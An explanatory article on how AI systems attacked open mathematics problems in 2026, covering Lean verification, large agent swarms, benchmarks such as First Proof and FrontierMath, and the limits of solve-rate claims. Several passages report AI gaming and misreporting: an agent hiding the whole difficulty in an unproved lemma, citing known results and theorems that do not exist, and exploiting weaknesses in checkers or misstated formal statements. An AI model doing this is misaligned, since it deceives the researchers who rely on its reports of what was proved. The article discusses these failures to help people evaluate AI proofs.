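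When the agent failed, it often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left that lemma as `sorry`. Telling it not to do this didn't help. In other cases it left a lemma unproved, claiming it was a known result when no such result existed. A referee might have overlooked either gap in a prose proof, but in Lean the gap is visible because the `sorry` stays in the file.

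### Evolving programs that build examples

Some open problems ask for an object rather than a proof, such as a large set of points with a special property. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, looks for such objects by improving computer programs that construct them. A person first writes a separate program to score the results. A language model then writes variations on the best programs, the system runs and scores them, and the next round starts from those with high scores.

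FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points, when the previous record was 496. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line. Here each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and counting wraps round from 2 to 0. FunSearch found the set by evolving a rule for deciding which points to add first. Any two points have exactly one third point in line with them, so a computer can confirm the result by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set.

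AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, evolves whole files of code and has improved records on many more problems. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

Unlike Lean's verdict, a score lets these systems measure partial progress. A set of 500 points is better than one of 490, even if both fall short of the record. But showing that no better set exists still takes a proof.

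Tsoukalas and colleagues have combined the two approaches. They asked AlphaProof Nexus to prove that a certain optimisation algorithm converges at a given speed, and let it change the algorithm's step sizes while it searched for a proof. It found new step sizes for which the stronger guarantee holds. In another project, experiments with AlphaEvolve helped the researchers formulate two conjectures about reconstructing networks from their parts, and AlphaProof Nexus proved one of them.

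### Large groups of agents

Many agents can explore different ideas at once, but if they all read one another's notes, they may settle on the same wrong approach. OpenAI published a prompt meant to prevent this. It had used the prompt with up to 64 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to solve a 50-year-old problem about networks. According to The Decoder, most of the agents weren't told which approach looked most promising. Other agents checked every candidate proof against a list of typical errors. OpenAI instructed the model to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up, and it finished in one. A mathematician quoted by Scientific American thought most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the necessary effort.

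In August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the model produced more than 600 initial ideas, directed about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens. It proved that more than 66 per cent of these zeros lie on the line, where earlier proofs had reached about 42 per cent. People then condensed the argument, and a Lean version followed.

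### Lean from the start, or prose first?

The main reason to write proofs in Lean from the start is to keep errors from spreading. A mistake on page 3 of a prose proof can invalidate the next 50 pages, and an agent that uses another agent's lemma also inherits any mistakes in it. Once Lean's kernel has accepted a lemma, every agent can use it without rereading the proof. Mathematicians also save time, because they can ignore whatever fails the check. Those who collaborated with Tsoukalas and colleagues found even unfinished Lean proofs useful, since they could go straight to the gaps.

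Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives models 68 open conjectures and accepts only a Lean proof or disproof of each. Every model gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Nobody has to referee the answers, but people did have to check beforehand that the formal statements were right. That check matters because a system can prove a misstated problem, as AlphaProof Nexus did on two Erdős problems whose formal statements used the wrong notion of density. The researchers had to correct the statements and run it again.

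One reason to start in prose is that Mathlib covers some subjects much better than others. AlphaProof Nexus has mostly succeeded in areas such as combinatorics and number theory, where the library is well developed. In a subject that Mathlib hardly covers, an agent would have to formalise the basic definitions and theorems before it could start on the problem. An agent can also write down ideas in prose while they are still vague. In the paper on independent sets, for instance, the human authors kept only the statements from some parts of Aletheia's work and found their own proofs.

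In 2025 the strongest objection to searching in prose was that somebody had to translate the result into Lean by hand or wait for referees, but this objection has weakened now that AI can do the translation. Searching in prose and searching in Lean have also become more alike. AlphaProof Nexus reasons in prose and writes a plan in ordinary language alongside its Lean code, and Epoch AI gives its models an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. The practical choice is whether to run Lean after every edit or only when the argument seems complete. Frequent checks are most useful when an argument is long and its parts are easy to state in Lean, while late checks suit a search that may abandon most of its ideas within an hour.

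### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's largest published search found its proof first and wrote the Lean version afterwards. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For a fluid of constant density with velocity u, pressure p, viscosity ν and outside force f, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side is the sum of internal friction, pressure and the outside force (with the density set to 1). The condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed.

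The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow that starts smoothly stays smooth forever if no outside force acts on it. Under C and D, there is a smooth start and a smooth force for which no smooth flow lasts forever. A and C are about fluid filling all of space, while B and D are about flows that repeat in space.

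OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of statements C and D. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force makes its speed grow without limit in a finite time, which is called blow-up. Its total energy stays finite. The theorem doesn't settle A or B, which involve no external force, and Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people mean the unforced question when they speak of the Navier–Stokes problem.

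Blow-up would be easy to produce if the force didn't have to be smooth. Choose any flow u that satisfies ∇ · u = 0 and blows up, and rearrange the equation:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p.

With this force, u is automatically a solution. But the terms on the right normally blow up along with u, so the force f becomes infinite too. The agents had to find a flow whose terms grow without limit but cancel precisely enough to keep f smooth.

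Their flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long thin thread. A rough calculation shows how its speed can grow without extra energy. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed. If the core shrinks to half its width and keeps its length, it has a quarter of the volume, so its speed can double without changing its energy.

The general approach came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had built blow-ups from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force could be rough, and the Clay rules require a smooth one. The remaining task was to build such a sequence with a smooth combined force.

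### How the run worked

OpenAI started the search on 1 September 2026 after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. The rumours later became the subject of a dispute over credit. OpenAI set a model still in training to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups received statements A and B, and separate groups received C and D, so OpenAI didn't have to guess whether smoothness or blow-up was the right answer.

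OpenAI also gave the agents some problems it considered easier. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that an Euler flow can blow up even with no outside force. The company hadn't expected this result. In response, staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a newer version of the model when one became available.

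The groups had so far been encouraged to try different approaches. Staff later used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received such prompts. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then needed 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. This step took about a sixth of the total time, which supports the case for working in prose first, though OpenAI hasn't said how much computing it used.

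The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, each would have written about 13 million tokens, or 41 a second, and sent a message every 20 minutes. A single model writing 50 tokens a second would need about 82 years to write as much.

OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside guess that OpenAI's own computing cost was closer to $1 million, since public prices include a profit. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model.

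### Did it need ten thousand agents?

A month later OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published 372 families of results. Most took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In August OpenAI had announced solutions to ten problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

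| Search | Agents | Time | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network problem (GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra) | up to 64 | about 1 hour | not disclosed |
| Zeros of the zeta function | about 60 | not disclosed | 31 million |
| Euler equations | nearly 100 | about 50 hours | not disclosed |
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean | 130 billion |
| October 2026 problems | mostly a single prompt | about 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result | not disclosed |

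ChatGPT Pro may run several lines of reasoning at once, so three hours of its computing can't be converted exactly into tokens. If it ran 20 lines at 50 tokens a second each, it would generate about 11 million tokens in three hours. The Navier–Stokes search would then have used roughly 12,000 times as many tokens as a typical October result.

The October results show that many open problems don't need a large group of agents, but they don't show that Navier–Stokes needed one. OpenAI hasn't reported giving the same model a single prompt on Navier–Stokes, or setting 10,000 agents to work on the October problems that went unsolved. The problems also differed in difficulty, and during the September run people decided which problem got more agents and which ideas to share. The Euler result may have helped more than several thousand extra agents would have.

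The communication between agents may not have been essential, even if the size of the run was. Ten thousand agents working separately would also have written 130 billion tokens. To measure what communication adds, researchers could attempt the same unsolved problems in three ways, with the same number of tokens each time: one long attempt, many separate attempts, and a group of agents that share notes. Tsoukalas and colleagues made the closest comparison so far, in which sharing partial proofs and calling AlphaProof saved money on two problems and wasted it on most of the others. They used ten agents at a time, and nobody has published a test with thousands.

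## Which open problems has AI solved, and how often does it succeed?

Until 2025, researchers measured mathematical AI mainly by school contests. AlphaProof and its companion geometry program reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. A general-purpose model scored 35 out of 42 in 2025, enough for gold, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). In July 2026 AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had earned full marks on that year's problems. The system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), whose training method is public, scored 30 at the same contest, one point above the gold cutoff. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, though its own grader had rated those two proofs much higher.

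### Unpublished problems: First Proof

First Proof uses research problems that have been solved but not published. It tests only the last stage of research, when somebody has found the question and the right concepts and only the proof is missing. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, presents this as a first step and adds that the earlier stages need testing too.

In February 2026 First Proof's organisers posted ten problems with encrypted solutions and gave companies and the public a week to try them. AI systems together solved at least six, according to Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*. But some answers were almost impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much people had contributed. OpenAI, for example, first thought its model's proof for problem 2 was correct but later accepted that it was wrong. Its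 staff sometimes suggested that the model return to a promising strategy, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes much stricter rules. Contributors had to supply a proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. They first tried their problems on several AI models, with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers kept. The organisers then ran four systems themselves, giving each 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help after the start.

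Thirty mathematicians refereed the 39 answers without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections the referee would trust any competent specialist to make without needing to see them.

| System | Answers that passed | Computing cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $531 |
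| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked from one prompt per problem. The other three are harnesses, programs that call existing models many times and combine the results. ProofCouncil produced no answer to problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its main model, solved that problem. This is why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credited the best system with "six or seven" of the ten. Timeouts also spoiled part of the run of Momus, which Arora built with Liam Fowl, so its score is probably too low.

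The UCLA harness, whose principal investigators include Tao, also used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. It cost 41 times as much as the model alone and earned passes on the same five problems. ProofCouncil did better, passing two problems that the model alone had failed. One was whether a randomly disturbed heat equation can settle into more than one long-run pattern. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to show that it can't. ProofCouncil found a different proof that established a stronger result along the way, and all three referees called the proof essentially flawless.

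The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Two mathematicians had worked for four or five months on the question behind problem 6, about lattices built from trees, but two AI systems solved the problem essentially without flaws. Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work, but every system failed to solve it. ChatGPT's answer cited a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributing it to an earlier paper by the problem's author that contains no such theorem.

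Abouzaid and colleagues found that many answers explained routine steps in great detail but skimmed over the hardest ones. AI did best when a problem resembled published work. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently answered, and three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Some copied his terms and labels without crediting him, which Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would have treated as plagiarism by a human author. The answers still passed because the referees had been told to put correctness first.

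The organisers changed the scoring for the third batch, released on 14 October 2026. Each answer received a correctness score between −1 and 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. A blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored zero, while a wrong proof could score below zero. *From Solvers to Research* explains that the negative scores penalise a system for wasting people's time with a bad proof.

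*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems, so three of its five submitted answers were right. The new problems could have proofs of up to twelve pages, but nobody knows whether they were harder overall. ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine is therefore only weak evidence of how much AI improved between June and October.

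### The main results of 2026

First Proof's problems all had solutions when AI tried them. The results in the next table concern questions that nobody had answered.

| Date in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Can n points have many more than n pairs at distance one? | Yes, against Erdős's conjecture |
| July | Does every well-connected network have a cycle double cover? | Yes |
| July | Does a constant Jacobian determinant make a polynomial map reversible? | Not in three or more dimensions |
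| August | Ten problems from geometry, algebra and computing | New results on all ten |
| October | Does the logic problem 3-SAT need exponential time? | No |
| November | Can quantum computers save exponentially many reads on typical data? | No, for yes-or-no questions |
| December | Is there only one smooth four-dimensional sphere? | No |

**Unit distances.** Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length one have four pairs at distance one. In 1946, Erdős asked for the largest number of such pairs that n points in a plane can have. A suitable square grid has more than n pairs, by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the model OpenAI used in May found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed positive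 δ and infinitely many values of n. For the grid, the exponent approaches 1 as n grows.

A group including Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has already built on this disproof in a paper showing that the sum-product conjecture fails for real numbers. The conjecture said roughly that a finite set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. The version for whole numbers was still on a list of open problems that Bloom helped compile in August.

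In July, OpenAI's agents proved the cycle double cover conjecture in an hour. The conjecture is that every network that stays connected after the loss of any single link has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces form such a collection, because every edge borders two faces. Noga Alon of Princeton University said in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) that the conjecture had received considerable attention and that the proof was surprisingly short.

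The **Jacobian conjecture** dates from 1939 and is about polynomial maps, which compute new coordinates for a point by adding and multiplying the old ones. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first reverses it.

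On 19 July Levent Alpöge presented a map of three-dimensional space that is a counterexample to the conjecture, and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. A reader can check it by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. The map also disproves the conjecture in higher dimensions, since one can leave the extra coordinates unchanged, but it doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

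**Ten results in August.** The problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* range from how densely spheres can fill space to how hard it is to find the lattice point nearest a given point, a question related to cryptography. An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, and people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. The model then wrote the Lean proofs.

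Three of the ten are fairly easy to state:

- A group is a collection of symmetries with a rule for combining them, and it is sofic if permutations of finite sets can imitate it as closely as anyone likes. Nobody had known whether any group fails to be sofic. OpenAI's model constructed one.
- Among any six people, there are always three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. With k kinds of relationship instead of two, the group has to be larger to force such a trio. It needs 17 people for three kinds, and the model proved that the number grows faster than cᵏ for any fixed c.
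- Consider a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. On a line, the longest such shape has length 2, and in the plane the largest has area 4.5. The model determined the maximum volume in every dimension.

Bloom, who runs a database of Erdős's problems, called the August results "big news" and ranked them above the unit distance result, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He has criticized AI announcements about Erdős problems because many of the solutions needed only small changes to known methods. But in the paper on Epoch AI's benchmark of such problems, he singles out the unit distance conjecture and two of the August problems as famous questions with a long record of partial results, and he regards their solution as a turning point for AI in mathematical research.

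In late October OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-discovered algorithm that refutes the **Exponential Time Hypothesis**, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions on three variables at a time. The task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but each still took about cⁿ steps for some fixed c above 1, and the hypothesis said that no method could avoid this. The new algorithms take fewer than cⁿ steps for every c above 1 once n is large enough. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many theorems about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and no longer have that support. The new algorithms can still take far longer than any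 fixed power of n, so they don't settle P versus NP.

**The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.** Some quantum algorithms can answer a question after reading exponentially less of the data than any ordinary program must. In the known cases, the data have a special structure, such as a hidden repeating pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that this structure is essential, and that for a yes-or-no question about random data, an ordinary program can match the quantum computer's answer on most inputs with at most polynomially more reads. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved this with a research system that ran a non-public Anthropic model. Aaronson wrote that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. There is also a Lean version of the proof.

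**Exotic spheres.** In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model constructed counterexamples to the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture said that any smooth space continuously equivalent to the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. The four-dimensional sphere is the set of points at distance one from a centre in five-dimensional space, just as an ordinary sphere is in three-dimensional space. Two spaces are continuously equivalent if a continuous, reversible map connects them, and smoothly equivalent if the map is also smooth, with no corners or creases. A space that is equivalent to a sphere in the first sense but not the second is called an exotic sphere. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but the four-dimensional question had stayed open. The news site GeekRadar reported that the main result has a proof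 in Lean.

The autumn also brought AI proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations, quantum Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis.

### Why a list of successes gives no solve rate

Companies usually don't report their failures, so these results don't show how often AI succeeds. In August OpenAI named ten solved problems. The solve rate would be 50 per cent if its model had tried 20 problems, but 1 per cent if it had tried 1,000. At $2,000 each, 1,000 attempts would cost $2 million, or $200,000 per solution.

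In his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that "successes are announced and failures are not". He also complained that companies often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance and the overlap with earlier literature. Epoch AI adds that announcements rarely show how other models do on the same problems.

A count of "open problems solved" can include problems whose solutions were already published, unless somebody checks. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The model had found existing papers that solved them, and Bloom's database had listed the problems as open only because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted his post, and the mistake embarrassed OpenAI.

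Testing other models after an announcement creates a different bias. After OpenAI reported that a non-sofic group exists, people got GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable to prove it in ordinary chats, according to a comment Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This suggests that existing models could already have solved some problems before anyone asked them to. But the testers chose this problem knowing that an AI could solve it, so the result doesn't show how a model would do on a problem that is still open.

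### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI disclosed how many problems it attempted for its largest release, about 4,000. The release contained 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) treats each group as one problem. It reports that OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and said it had solved special cases of another 27 per cent.

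| Outcome | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | about 37 | 0.9% |
| No published result | about 3,630 | 90.7% |

The solve rate is about 9 per cent counting every published result, or about 6 per cent counting only full solutions. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers and corrected 14 others, which hardly changes either figure.

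Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument. It is therefore unlikely that the model produced the release as a whole mainly by searching through large numbers of cases, which is how computers have long been able to find counterexamples. Some counterexamples also take a long argument to construct.

The best-known result is about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in the strip of complex numbers with real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that their real part is always 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin region along each edge of the strip, which gets narrower farther up. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are symmetric about 1/2, none in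 the strip has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

The proof shows that the standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by at most about x^(7/8), a much better bound than before. For x = 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, compared with some 1.8 × 10²² primes. Under the full hypothesis, the error would be only about 10¹². Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the hypothesis. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function.

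Another result extends work on a question that Hilbert asked in 1900. He wanted a procedure to decide whether any given equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication has a solution in whole numbers. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure can exist, but they didn't know whether one exists for solutions in fractions.

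The natural way to show that no such procedure exists was to use equations to describe the whole numbers among the fractions. A procedure for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, and no procedure for whole numbers can exist. Nobody could find a suitable description. OpenAI's model found a 62-page proof that does not need one and concludes that no procedure exists for fractions either. The proof depends on two other new results in the same release, so an error in either could undermine it.

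### What depends on the choice of 4,000 problems

OpenAI's solve rate of 9 per cent depends as much on which problems were on its list as on its model. If half of the 4,000 problems were obscure and half were famous, and the model solved 300 of the obscure ones and 72 of the famous ones, its rates would be 15 per cent and 3.6 per cent, and its overall rate would still be 9.3 per cent. With a different mix, the same model would have had a different overall rate. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45 per cent. The two figures are hard to compare without knowing how the company chose each set of problems.

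There is some evidence that the model also succeeded on important problems. Leech and colleagues count 90 results on problems from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's model tried at most 500 of these, so it got a result on at least 18 per cent of those it tried, about twice its rate on the whole set. But AI systems compiled the list, and they may rate a problem as important because many people have written about it. More writing also gives a model more partial results to combine.

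OpenAI didn't use the same amount of computing on every problem either. It said that the result on zeta zeros didn't come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues estimate the usual cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If OpenAI gave extra computing to the most promising problems, the 9 per cent overstates what the standard procedure would achieve. To remove this uncertainty, OpenAI would have to publish all 4,000 problems, with the date it chose each one and the amount of computing it used on each. It published the prompts for only ten of the results.

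### Lists fixed in advance

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems fixes the list before the models try it. The benchmark had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Each asks for something that a program can check, such as a matrix or a polynomial. Mathematicians place each problem in one of four tiers of significance:

| Tier | What a solution would mean |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | At least two independent teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old |
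| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy to produce work of this standard regularly |
| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would try to understand the outline |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about it |

The first AI solution came in March 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a moderately interesting problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models could also solve it at least some of the time. In July, Epoch AI removed the problem after deciding it wasn't notable enough.

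A larger success followed in August, when a researcher from Anthropic reported a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows and credited three people and Claude. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Apart from tables with one or two rows, the number of rows must be a multiple of four, and 668 was the smallest such number for which nobody had found a table. Anyone can check the reported table by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* marks the problem as solved by AI, but provisionally, in case people supplied important ideas.

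How Epoch AI assigns credit also affects the score. One problem is to find a polynomial whose roots have exactly the symmetries of the Mathieu group M₂₃, a set of 10,200,960 permutations of 23 objects. Epoch AI first listed it as solved by humans, although the solvers had used AI so heavily that one of them thought it practically impossible to separate the contributions. In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people probably wouldn't have solved without AI. It suggests counting these as AI solutions when a study needs only two categories.

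Even a perfect system couldn't score 100 per cent. Some problems require finding an object that may not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the list has no solution of the required kind, which would leave 30 to 45 solvable problems on a list of 50. Epoch AI has also removed several problems, some because their checking programs weren't reliable enough and others because they turned out to be too minor. If it dropped problems as too minor mainly after AI had solved them, the benchmark would understate AI's success.

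The website stopped displaying failed attempts in June, so it now shows which problems AI has solved but not how many attempts each model needed. One problem Epoch AI has listed is to find elliptic curves of large rank, which are cubic equations whose solutions in fractions form many independent families. In November Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described the race to find such curves as a sign of AI's current limits.

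FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark that requires a Lean proof or disproof, gives a cleaner count. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from 652 open problems because they seemed difficult and interesting. He included a conjecture only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

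With only two successes, the estimate is imprecise. If the 68 were a random sample of such problems, the model's underlying rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.4 to 10 per cent. That range includes the October rate of 6 to 9 per cent, though OpenAI used a different model and a different kind of list. Requiring Lean may also lower the score. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that formalising a major result is almost a separate project, and a model may find a correct proof but fail to write it in Lean within the budget.

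GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch but only two of Epoch AI's 68. First Proof's contributors had already found proofs of at most twelve pages, and they accepted answers in ordinary prose. Mathematicians had failed for decades to settle Bloom's conjectures, and nobody knew whether any had a short proof. The model's 70 per cent success rate on First Proof is a fair estimate of how often it can prove what a specialist has recently proved, but not of how often it can solve a well-known open problem.

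Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more conjectures. One was the oldest on the list, posed by Erdős in 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first n powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, form such a set, and the largest is 2ⁿ⁻¹. Other sets can have a slightly smaller largest number, such as 3, 5, 6 and 7, where it is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The model disproved this by showing that, for suitable n, the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

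| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74, on colouring networks | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126, on the prime factors of sums | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1, on sets with distinct sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548, on trees inside networks | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571, on networks that avoid a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture, compared with about $10,000 per solution in the benchmark run. Extra attempts helped on conjectures 1, 548 and 571, which the model solved only some of the time, but not on most of the rest. Epoch AI completed two to five attempts on each of 56 other conjectures, 172 in all, and the model solved none of them.

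## What does a successful Lean check establish?

About 45 per cent of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code. According to Xena, a blog run by Kevin Buzzard, such code can be strong evidence that a paper is correct, even though people had found bugs in Lean shortly before the release and AI systems sometimes cheat on tests. But if an AI system wrote the code, readers should first check that the formal statement matches the paper's, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that the proof is valid.

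The less a reader trusts a proof's author, the more testing the proof needs. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which mislead the user or exploit bugs. It counts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. The label need not imply intent, since training alone can lead a system to exploit a checker's weaknesses.

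### Does the formal statement match the intended one?

Fermat's Last Theorem applies only to positive whole numbers. Buzzard gives a faulty attempt to state it in Lean, which reads, with the letters changed:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers. The definition compiles and looks right, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, the two sides are equal. Requiring x and y to be greater than 0 would fix the statement.

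This mistake would do little harm to anyone trying to prove the theorem. Lean lets people write down false statements, but a sound kernel won't accept a proof of one, so every attempt would fail until somebody noticed the zeros. The mistake would matter more if a system were asked to prove or disprove the statement, as Epoch AI does with its Erdős problems. The system could offer the three zeros as a counterexample, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof, though it has no bearing on what Fermat claimed.

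A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Suppose someone mistakenly added the condition n < 3 to a statement that already required n ≥ 3. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would apply to no number, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof. Lean's conventions make subtler mistakes easy. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0, and dividing by 0 also gives 0. A formula copied from a paper can therefore mean something different in Lean.

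No program can confirm that a formal statement matches what a mathematician had in mind. Somebody who knows both Lean and the subject has to read it. That person can skip the proof, however long, but has to read the definitions that the statement uses and any definitions those depend on. This takes a minute for Fermat's Last Theorem. People have already reviewed the definitions in Mathlib, but a statement that needs a concept missing from Mathlib takes far longer to check.

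The Hodge conjecture, a Millennium Prize problem in geometry, is an example. In November 2026 a proposed Lean version relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib just to state the conjecture, without proving anything about it.

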